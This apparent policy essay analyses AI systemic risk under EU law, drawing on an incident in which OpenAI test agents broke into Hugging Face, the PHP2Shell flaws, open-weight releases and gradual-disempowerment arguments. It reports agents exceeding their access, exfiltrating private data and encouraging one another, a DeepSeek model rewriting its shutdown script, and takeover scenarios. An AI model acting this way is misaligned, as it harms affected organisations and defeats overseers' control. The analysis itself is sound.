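| 10–12 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems and extend their access over a weekend |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and removed the intruders, makes the attack public |
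| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation, and OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face caught the agents within about five days. OpenAI's alert came about eight days after the break-in and more than seven weeks after its own staff had seen the first signs. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That may be true, but according to its August account, the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

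The damage was limited. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials at Hugging Face, which found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. According to OpenAI, they also ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face could rebuild servers and replace credentials, but nobody can be sure of recovering data that has been public. If the agents had altered a popular model, everyone who downloaded it could have received the same fault.

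The reaction in Brussels was mostly about how the EU learned of the incident. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, and Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit has 36 staff.

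OpenAI went public two days after its alert, and the Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so the blog post alone doesn't show that OpenAI reported too late. The law's scope may be the more serious gap. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that the EU's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to providers that put models on the EU market, and this model was for internal research only. The AI Office could also act through GPT-5.6 Sol, but a company could do similar damage with an unreleased model alone.

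### What a 35-second halt can prevent

Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts about 17,600 recovered agent actions over roughly four and a half days. That is an average of

17,600 / (4.5 × 24 × 60) ≈ 2.7 actions per minute.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At their average rate in July, the agents would have taken one or two more actions in that time. But someone first has to give the order, and OpenAI's targets of 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 to check it would have left time for about 160 actions. In July, Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems before OpenAI's alert, so a faster halt system alone would not have protected it.

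Earlier detection would have helped more. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The system did not run on these tests in July. The estimate is plausible but somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from this incident, and the next one may look different. People had also seen warning signs in late May, but the tests continued. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run.

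Halting the model also can't undo what it has already done. If an agent has started a program on another company's server, that program may keep running after the model stops.

### The PHP flaws

PHP runs about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two flaws that, under the right conditions, let an outsider without a password run code on a server. A developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody could then show how to exploit it, and the security team could not agree on a fix. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault the same day.

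PHP's maintainers kept the flaws secret while they prepared a fix. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes their plan to give the fix to the biggest web hosts before releasing it publicly, so that a large part of the internet would already be safe when attackers could study it. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' official identification numbers began to circulate online. PHP published the fixes on 21 October, a day early.

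Many site owners responded to the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, before they knew what attackers would do. Irei (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* also lists the Internet Archive among the affected sites. Banks in Japan went offline, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked.

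The first confirmed successes were on decoys, servers that researchers leave open to attack on purpose. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports 35 of them by 26 October. The researcher who ran the decoys had set them up in a way that made the attack easier, so the results show that it can work but not that it works on most servers. Another group's sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries.

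Attacks on real systems came to light three days later. The security firm Dream said it had found 24 compromised firewalls, two of which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA declined to comment on the report. Even if Dream is right about all 24, this was a targeted operation, not the mass attack many people had feared.

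### The race between patches and attacks

Once a flaw is public, attackers try to build a working attack before system owners install the fix. The speed of a cyberattack depends on which happens first.

If owners patch half of the remaining unpatched systems every 30 days, the share still exposed after *t* days is 0.5^(t/30). About 98% of the systems are exposed if a working attack arrives after one day, compared with 50% if it arrives after 30 days.

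Faster patching helps much less against an attack that arrives within a day than against one that arrives after 30 days. If owners fixed half of the remaining systems every 15 days instead of every 30, the share exposed after 30 days would fall from 50% to 25%, but the share exposed after one day would still be over 95%. Nearly all the protection against the faster attack has to be in place before the flaw becomes public, which is why big web hosts should get the fix early. If hosts that run 40% of all servers had installed it in secret, about 59% of servers would be exposed after one day instead of 98%.

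The model assumes that every system can eventually get the fix. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions receive no official one. About three in four of the PHP services that reveal their version run 8.1 or older, according to Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*. If those systems stay exposed indefinitely, the numbers look very different:

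| A working attack arrives after | Exposed if every system can be fixed | Exposed if three in four can't be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% | 99% |
| 7 days | 85% | 96% |
| 30 days | 50% | 88% |
| 90 days | 13% | 78% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because some owners will move to a newer version and other companies may supply unofficial fixes for old ones. But it shows that attackers can still find plenty of vulnerable sites after the best-maintained ones have been patched.

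How much time owners had in October depends on what counts as an attack:

| Date in 2026 | Days from the public fix | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 71 before | Calif and OpenAI report the fault to PHP |
| 17 October | 4 before | Amazon's sensors record the first attempts |
| 20 October | 1 before | News of the flaws leaks |
| 21 October | 0 | PHP publishes the fixes |
| 23–24 October | 2–3 after | Most of the attacks on the 24 firewalls take place |

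Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, adds that mass activity began soon after the fixes came out. On these dates, the first attempt came before disclosure, and the first reported break-ins came two or three days after it. If the number of exposed systems halved every 30 days, about 95% of them would still have been exposed after two days. One case can't establish how fast attackers usually are, and this flaw drew far more attention than most.

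An attempted attack does not necessarily work, however. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, found on 23 October that most of the published attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. To threaten most of the exposed systems, an attack has to work on many different configurations, and no such attack was publicly available by 26 October. The security firm Trail of Bits said it had built one that worked on standard configurations but had not released it. A reliable attack was therefore possible within days, and system owners were partly protected because those known to have one kept it private.

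### Many people with a small chance each

Whether an attack happens at all depends partly on how many people are able to carry one out. Suppose each of *N* capable people has a small, independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With *p* at one in a million, the result depends almost entirely on *N*:

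| People with the capability | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% |

Wider access to a capability can matter more than its peak. If each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking, a very advanced model that a thousand people can use to cause €100 billion of damage is a smaller risk than a weaker one that a million people can use to cause €1 billion. Multiplying the damage from one attack by the chance that any attack happens gives €100 million for the advanced model and about €630 million for the weaker one. The advanced model would have to enable over 600 times as much damage as the weaker one to be the bigger risk. A provider that tests only what its best model can do will miss the effect of wider access.

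The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Humanity has drawn many useful balls and some that did both good and harm, but it may one day draw a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. States have kept nuclear weapons to themselves largely because the materials are hard to make. If anyone could have built a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials, a tiny share of people could have destroyed many cities.

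Bostrom hypothesizes that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He does not claim that such a technology certainly exists. The main remedies he considers are much more effective preventive policing and stronger global governance, both of which could be abused. Cyberattacks are a weaker example than homemade nuclear bombs, since people can often patch the software and restore what they have lost, while no comparable fix protects a city from a nuclear explosion.

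The formula is also easy to misuse, because nobody knows *p*. Among a million people, the chance of an attack is 63% if *p* is one in a million, but only 1% if it is one in a hundred million. People who seek out a dangerous capability may be more likely to use it than the average person. Safeguards can lower *p*. After the July incident, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. A reduction that large would roughly offset a hundredfold increase in users, but only for people who can't remove the safeguards.

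The formula also assumes that attackers act independently, which is doubtful. In the July test, some agents refused to take part after seeing what the others were doing, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The break-in happened because others carried on, as the formula would suggest. But the agents also influenced one another: one hesitated to attack a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. The formula gives only the chance of a first willing attacker, who can turn into many when people or agents share methods and encourage each other.

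### Whether defenders can keep up

The same formula applies to defenders, who have the same models. If each of 1,000 researchers has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is over 99.99%. For PHP, two teams reported the same fault on the same day, and a third company, Wiz, reported another way to exploit it within two weeks. These reports help defenders, but their timing also suggests that attackers could have found the fault at about the same time. Whittaker thinks the attackers behind the attempts on 17 October had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

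An attacker needs only one exposed system, while defenders need someone to find the flaw, maintainers to write a fix that doesn't break other software, and millions of owners to install it. The public fix for PHP came 71 days after the first report of a working attack. On 19 November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported seven more critical fixes, one of which was needed because an October fix had been incomplete.

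AI also adds to the maintainers' work. Between 1 July and late October, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and reviewed more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to check and group reports, but people still make every decision and work on every fix. This suggests that AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them, at least in projects with few maintainers. More funding for such projects might therefore improve security as much as a better model would.

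Attackers need preparation as well as skill. The group that Dream described started from about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed them by location and version to 240 targets, and compromised 24. It needed an attack tailored to one type of firewall and a second flaw to gain full control. Dream found traces of Claude Code and two Chinese AI models, DeepSeek and Kimi, so the attackers apparently had AI help and still had to do a lot of preparation. An amateur with the same models might have failed. However, AI agents are getting better at preparation, as the July incident showed, so this barrier may not last.

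The feared mass attack did not follow, which is the best evidence for the optimists. In December, Irei was still asking whether the industry had overreacted. Whittaker credits the early distribution of the fix, the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, and luck. It is hard to tell how much each contributed, because owners took precautions at the same time. If sites go offline and thousands of administrators patch their servers overnight, a week without a mass attack doesn't prove that the danger was small. Some of the harm may also be yet to come, because on 22 of the 24 firewalls the attackers only left themselves a way back in.

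The share of systems still exposed when a reliable attack becomes public would be better evidence. Censys measures how quickly owners install the fixes, so researchers could estimate that share if such an attack appeared. So far, the events of October show that a coordinated defence can stay ahead of attackers for the first few days when the flaws are hard to exploit. They are much weaker evidence about flaws that are easy to exploit or that an attacker finds first.

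The Hugging Face incident more directly supports the argument that AI helps defenders. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, and its staff used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The attackers' models had run with reduced safeguards, but the leading commercial models that staff tried first had full safeguards, which blocked the analysis because it contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers.

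Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But a provider can't always tell a defender from an attacker. OpenAI therefore vets users, and it has admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. If a provider gave its strongest hacking capabilities to 10,000 vetted defenders, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of misusing them, the chance of at least one attack would be about 0.1%. With a million ordinary users, each with a 1 in a million chance, it would be about 63%. However, small organisations may struggle to pass the vetting, and an organisation under attack has no time to apply. Vetting also works only while attackers can't get an equally capable model elsewhere, for instance by downloading one.

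## Publishing model weights

Many AI providers publish their models' weights (parameters), so anyone can download the models for free and, with suitable hardware, run and change them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

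A company that hosts a model on its own servers can correct it, restrict it or switch it off. Once the company publishes the weights, it controls only its own copy. After the release of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, people discovered that it could generate child sexual abuse material. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the official distribution eventually ended but copies still circulate. The Code of Practice tells providers to withdraw or recall a model where necessary. If the weights are already public, a withdrawal stops only the official supply, and a recall would require everyone with a copy to cooperate.

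Publishing a model's weights also removes some safeguards, because a provider's filters run on its servers and don't come with the download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports on tests of a DeepSeek model by the research organisation Concordia AI. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the filters on and 40% without them.

### Irreversible acts and irreversible harms

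Publishing model weights is irreversible, but it may cause permanent harm, harm that is hard or easy to repair, or no harm at all. A hosted model can also cause permanent harm, since switching it off would not undo the deaths if it had helped someone release a deadly virus.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, which matters mainly because it lets the same harm happen again. Suppose a model helps a criminal destroy grid equipment that takes two years to replace. The damage is the same whether the model was hosted or published. But the provider of a hosted model can close the criminal's account and fix the safeguard that failed before anyone tries again, whereas a published model remains available for the next attack.

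The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a clear line separates reversible from irreversible harm. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) suggests asking what it would cost to reverse the harm. People can restore even a lost forest, though sometimes at a prohibitive price. Permanence alone also doesn't justify special precautions, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) extends the idea of irreversible harm to losses that people can repair only partly and not enough, and to losses where outsiders can't tell whether the repair is enough. The harm to victims of Grok's fake images fits this description fairly well.

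In identifying systemic risks, the Code reasonably treats permanent harm and harm that is very hard to repair alike. A provider deciding whether to publish model weights also has to consider whether it could reverse the decision.

### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's 1974 paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explains why it matters whether a decision can be reversed. Their example is a choice between preserving a redwood forest and letting loggers clear it. If the authorities preserve the forest and later learn that it has little value, they can still clear it, but they can't get it back if they clear it and then learn that it was valuable. Preserving the forest therefore has extra value, because only that choice lets them act on what they learn later. Claude Henry made a similar argument about investments in the same year.

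This extra value is called option value, or quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the decision-maker is uncertain, can't reverse at least one of the choices, and has a chance to learn more.

The same reasoning applies to a provider with a new model and two years to consider. If it publishes the weights now, the benefit is 10 a year. With probability *p* the model proves dangerous, and if the weights are public, it does harm of 200 in the second year. Publishing now is therefore worth

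10 + 10 − 200p = 20 − 200p.

Alternatively, the provider can host the model for the first year, which brings a benefit of only 6 because fewer people can use and adapt it. Assume that hosting is harmless and that the provider knows by the end of the year whether the model is dangerous. If it is safe, the provider publishes it and the second year brings 10. If not, the provider withdraws it and gets nothing. Waiting is worth

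6 + 10(1 − p) = 16 − 10p.

Waiting is better when 16 − 10p is greater than 20 − 200p, which means when *p* is above 4/190, or about 2.1%.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Host first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 16 |
| 1% | 18 | 15.9 |
| 2.1% | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| 5% | 10 | 15.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 15 |

At 5%, publishing now still has a positive expected value, so a provider that asked only whether the benefits exceed the risks would publish. It would give up 5.5 compared with waiting.

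The value of waiting depends heavily on what the provider learns, and a delay without good tests or monitoring mostly just reduces the value of publishing. If the provider learned nothing and published after a year anyway, waiting would be worth 16 − 200p, always 4 less than publishing now. If the year of hosting revealed a danger only half the time, waiting would be better only if p were above about 4.2%.

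The threshold also depends on the cost of repair. If people could undo all the harm for 50, the largest possible loss from publication would fall from 200 to 50, and the threshold would rise to 10%. This agrees with Sunstein's view that reversibility is a matter of degree, since the threshold rises gradually as repair gets cheaper.

The example also reduces the choice to publishing or not, though a provider could publish a smaller version or give the weights to selected researchers. *Information and the concept of option value* warns that some of the 1974 conclusions need changing when there are many intermediate choices. The example also measures every gain and loss on one scale. Sunstein argues that people who call the loss of a species irreversible often mean that the species is unique and no sum of money is equivalent to it. Someone who feels the same way about deaths from a biological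 attack may reject the number 200 altogether.

### Precaution on both sides

Nobody knows *p* for a new model, and the usual response to such uncertainty is the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under the Code's recital on the principle, providers need only project current trends forward when they identify systemic risks, and they don't have to keep weights private whenever they are unsure.

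Sunstein supports a narrower principle, under which regulators pay a premium to avoid irreversible harm while they gather information. But he points out that irreversible losses may be "on all sides". If a country replaces coal with nuclear power to limit climate change, it takes on other risks that may be irreversible, and it can't recover the money spent on the switch. A principle that forbids every risk of irreversible harm could forbid both action and inaction.

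Withholding a model's weights means losing the benefits of publishing them. Researchers can examine and modify published weights, and hospitals can use them without sending patients' data to another company. In July 2026, when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, the company's staff could use a model they ran themselves. Some people who worry about open models also accept such benefits. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and writes that Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weight models.

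Some losses from delaying publication of a model's weights are permanent. If a defender misses an attack because the model was unavailable for a year, publishing it later does not undo the attack. However, a provider can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to publish.

The exception is a delay that has permanent effects. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that without strong open models, the expertise to train and deploy AI could become concentrated in a few companies. Suppose a year's delay has a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of 50. Waiting is then worth 5 less, and the chance of danger above which waiting is better rises from 2.1% to about 4.7%. This strengthens the case for publishing, but in this example it doesn't justify publishing a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous.

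### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the larger one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their released models refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of the risk from open weights, because an attacker can train the refusals away.

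The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They then played that role. First they rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web search, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises. OpenAI did not release these versions.

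According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the test was meant to determine whether an attacker could bring the model up to the "High" threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

The company's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field, even after this training. It generally did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below the threshold, though the two were about equal on a set of outside biology tests. The retrained gpt-oss usually did slightly better in biology than the three Chinese open-weight models it was compared with. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched the unmodified gpt-oss.

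Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the Chinese models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. This strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk. A bigger limitation is that the test covered only the methods and tools available in August 2025. If someone finds a much better way to train gpt-oss in 2028, OpenAI could repeat the test but would have no way to withdraw the released weights.

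OpenAI treated publishing a model differently from hosting one. It could already offer ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product it treated as "High" in biology, because it could keep adjusting the product's safeguards. The researchers explain that because they lacked meaningful ways to intervene after releasing gpt-oss, they gave more weight to the harm the model would add to what existing technology already made possible.

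### Releases and rules in 2026

Several developers have since adopted similar tests. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, explained in July 2026 how it had assessed Inkling and Inkling-Small before releasing their weights. It ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access and, in one study, trained the models for worst-case capabilities. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

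The company called such a finding "important but not sufficient". It also asked whether people could use a harmful capability more easily because Inkling works with images and sound or is easy to customise. For future models it proposes stages such as monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders. At each stage it would choose the most open option the evidence supports. This applies the option value argument, because a model too risky to publish today could become safe to publish once defences improve.

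DeepSeek went further on paper. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese company published a summary of its policy on systemic risk. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, nearly the same four risks that the Code specifies. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the three tiers, which depend on how a model compares with existing ones:

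| Tier | Model's capability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | a standard safety assessment |
| L2 | at least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | analysis of "red lines", safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | at or above the frontier | the same committee's approval, and a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

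Under DeepSeek's policy, permission to host a model does not include permission to publish its weights. ChinaTechNews reports that before publication, DeepSeek tests the model in all four areas without the filters that protect its hosted service. It assigns a separate tier for each area because a model with mediocre average scores could still be the most dangerous in one of them. This is a sensible way to separate hosting from publication. But the policy relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin.

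It isn't clear whether the policy is in force. On 4 December the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

### When small additions add up

OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and DeepSeek all compare a new model with those already available. The reasoning is that only the additional, or marginal, risk counts. If an attacker can already download an equally good model, withholding another protects nobody and deprives everyone else of its benefits.

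This is often right for a single release. In the example above, suppose that if the provider's model is dangerous, there is a 50% chance that a competitor will publish an equally dangerous one by the second year. Waiting then prevents only half of the expected harm, and the threshold rises from 2.1% to about 4.4%. If the chance is 90%, the threshold is 40%.

Providers have some reason to expect such competition. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have been predicting a more closed Chinese AI industry since January 2025, yet the open releases have continued. But each provider can cite the others to justify its own release, as with marginal-risk clauses.

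A delay may be useful even when a competitor's release is certain. If owners fix half of the remaining systems every 30 days, the rate assumed for the PHP flaws, only about 6% would still be exposed after four months. If defenders use a hosted model to find flaws during that time, attackers who later download an equally capable model will find much less to attack.

The argument has a more basic weakness when each new model is compared with the best one already released. Suppose experts consider a score of 60 on some test dangerous, and the best downloadable model scores 45. Five providers then publish models in turn, each scoring 3 points higher than the last. Each provider can truthfully report that it added only 3 points, but the fifth model scores 60.

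DeepSeek's red lines partly solve this problem because an L2 model needs an analysis of how close it is to a fixed danger, as well as a comparison with other models. OpenAI's "net new" criterion instead compares risks with what was possible in about 2021, so a release in 2026 does not reset the starting point. A fixed starting point would make the fifth provider answer for 15 points after adding 3, which can seem unfair, but only that provider can still prevent the model from crossing the line.

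Small increases in capability could also accumulate unnoticed under the Code. A provider can get lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and it may disregard minor increases in capability if they cause no material increase in risk. The Code limits this problem by requiring that the reference model either went through the full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code was published. Comparing each new model with the same reference would prevent unnoticed accumulation, but the Code lets providers choose a newer reference that meets the conditions.

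Comparing models only by capability can also miss an increase in the number of users. A model that matches the best open one but runs on a laptop may give many more attackers the same abilities, which makes an attack more likely. Thinking Machines Lab was therefore right to consider accessibility separately from capability.

### Security duties after publication

The Code's rules on security rely on marginal risk too. Under Commitment 6, a provider has to protect its model from theft until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Theft adds no risk once anyone can download the model. The provider's other duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, continue after publication but become harder to carry out, because the provider can't see what people do with their own copies. It can still search public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse.

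Samwald and colleagues also exempt any model that is less capable than at least one model available for download. A single publication can therefore end the security duties for other companies' models. If ten providers each have an unpublished model that scores between 50 and 60, and someone else publishes one that scores 65, the Code allows all ten to stop protecting their weights.

This makes sense if the published model is better at everything, because a thief would gain little from stealing a weaker one. But the Code does not explain how to compare two models with different strengths. If the published model is better at mathematics and programming and one of the ten is better at biology, a thief could still gain a dangerous ability that nobody can download. Comparing models separately in each risk area, as DeepSeek does, would solve this problem.

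## Harms that build up slowly

Discrimination, environmental damage and the loss of human influence over society usually have no clear starting point, unlike the release of a model's weights or the CrowdStrike outage. They can affect millions of people, cause further harms and be hard to undo. But because they develop over years and through the choices of thousands of companies, they mostly lack two of the Code's six characteristics, high velocity and asymmetric impact, and critics fear that providers will neglect them.

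### One biased model in three places

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes how a single biased language model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation. Suppose employers and banks use the same model, and at each decision it lowers the chance of success for one group of people, group B, by a tenth. In group A, 60% of people get a job. The bank lends to 80% of group A's applicants who have a job and 20% of those who don't. For group B, the three figures are 54%, 72% and 18%. The share of each group that gets a loan is

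A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

B: 0.54 × 0.72 + 0.46 × 0.18 ≈ 47%.

Group B is about 16% less likely to get a loan, although no single decision was biased by more than 10%. If the bank switched to a perfectly fair model, group B's share would rise only to about 52%, because fewer of its members have jobs. An auditor who examined only the bank would then find nothing wrong.

Now suppose a social network uses the biased model to moderate posts, and the model removes more of group B's posts, including complaints about job rejections. The public and the authorities will then take longer to notice the problem. This cascade is slow, but it suppresses complaints that could help people stop it.

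Models can have such biases even after being trained against them. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), whom Hacker and colleagues cite, adapted the word-association tests that psychologists use to find hidden prejudice in people and gave them to eight models trained to avoid open bias. They found 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, such as a link between men and science. Those models are several generations old, and an association between words is weaker evidence of bias than a hiring decision.

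Research is mixed on whether more advanced models are more biased. According to Hacker and colleagues, larger models trained with feedback can show less explicit bias, but implicit bias seems to grow with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. The question matters legally because the AI Act covers only risks specific to the most advanced models.

### Three harms under both laws

Hacker and colleagues test discrimination, false information and environmental damage against the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and their own four criteria (scale, collective harm, possible irreversibility and complexity). Their conclusions are roughly as follows:

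| Harm | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Their four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination at scale | covered, since Article 34 names non-discrimination | covered, though the evidence on advanced models is mixed | systemic |
| False information from AI | covered if a designated platform or search engine builds in the AI | doubtful, since newer models make fewer errors | systemic once it damages shared trust in information |
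| Environmental damage | arguably covered, through health and fundamental rights | covered, since advanced models use far more energy | systemic |

Under the criterion of collective harm, a mistake can be serious without being systemic. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. That was terrible for him, but Hacker and colleagues would not call it systemic if such cases remain exceptional. Millions of smaller errors could be systemic if they led people to stop trusting news, official records or evidence in court, and correcting each error would not necessarily restore that trust.

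False information, however, is a difficult case under the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that measured error rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor GPT-4, both now very old models. If the error rate falls as models improve, the risk hardly seems specific to the most advanced ones. Hacker and colleagues suggest that newer models may still do more harm because their errors are more convincing, but they think this depends on the case.

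They are more confident that discrimination is a risk specific to advanced models, partly because people use these models for more purposes, which multiplies the effect of any bias. But if wider use makes discrimination specific to advanced models, it should make false information specific to them too. If an old model gives a million answers a day and 4% are false, it produces 40,000 false answers. A new model that gives 100 million answers a day with a 1% error rate produces a million.

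The argument about the environment has a different gap. The AI Act requires that a systemic risk's impact can spread across the value chain, but carbon dioxide spreads through the atmosphere. A provider could therefore reply that its model's emissions fail this condition, although every product that uses the model adds to them.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Slow harms could also end in catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system taking over the world's resources to pursue its goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

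Kasirzadeh illustrates the second type with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Then AI-driven cyberattacks cut off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders the emergency response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

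A simple model shows why a society might survive a shock at one time but not at another. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of up to 100. Each year AI causes damage that lowers this limit by 5, and repairs raise it by 3. After 30 years the limit has fallen to 40. A shock of 50, which the society would have survived at the start, now destroys it. An investigator might blame the shock alone, since nothing dramatic had happened before.

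In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the final attack is fast and may need only a few attackers, so a provider that looks for sudden harms would probably identify it. But the provider would underestimate its severity if it assumed society was as resilient as before.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing COVID-19, which disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how far a crisis can spread, but not that it would be permanent, since the world economy recovered.

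Another objection is that nobody can track so many small disruptions or predict how they will combine. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage because it reflects how societies work. Kasirzadeh also calls for monitoring in each sector, with the results shared between authorities. This is a good reason to collect data, but it doesn't yet make the hypothesis testable. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to identify the early warning signs that a society is close to collapse.

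### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control of society without a collapse or a rebellion by AI systems. In this scenario, companies use AI to replace workers, and later the managers who make decisions. Governments that need less human labour have less reason to represent their citizens. AI also produces more of the culture that shapes what people believe, which can make it harder for them to organise. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises and criticises this argument.

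Part of the mechanism is that workers lose bargaining power. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If half of all workers go on strike, it loses 40% of its revenue and probably has to negotiate. If AI companies later provide most of the revenue and wage taxes only 10%, the same strike costs the government 5% of its revenue.

For permanent disempowerment, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires that people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and never again have a realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI alone is not enough, because people delegate decisions all the time and can usually take them back. It would be hard to prove that disempowerment was permanent while it was happening, because someone could always hope that the next election or reform would reverse it.

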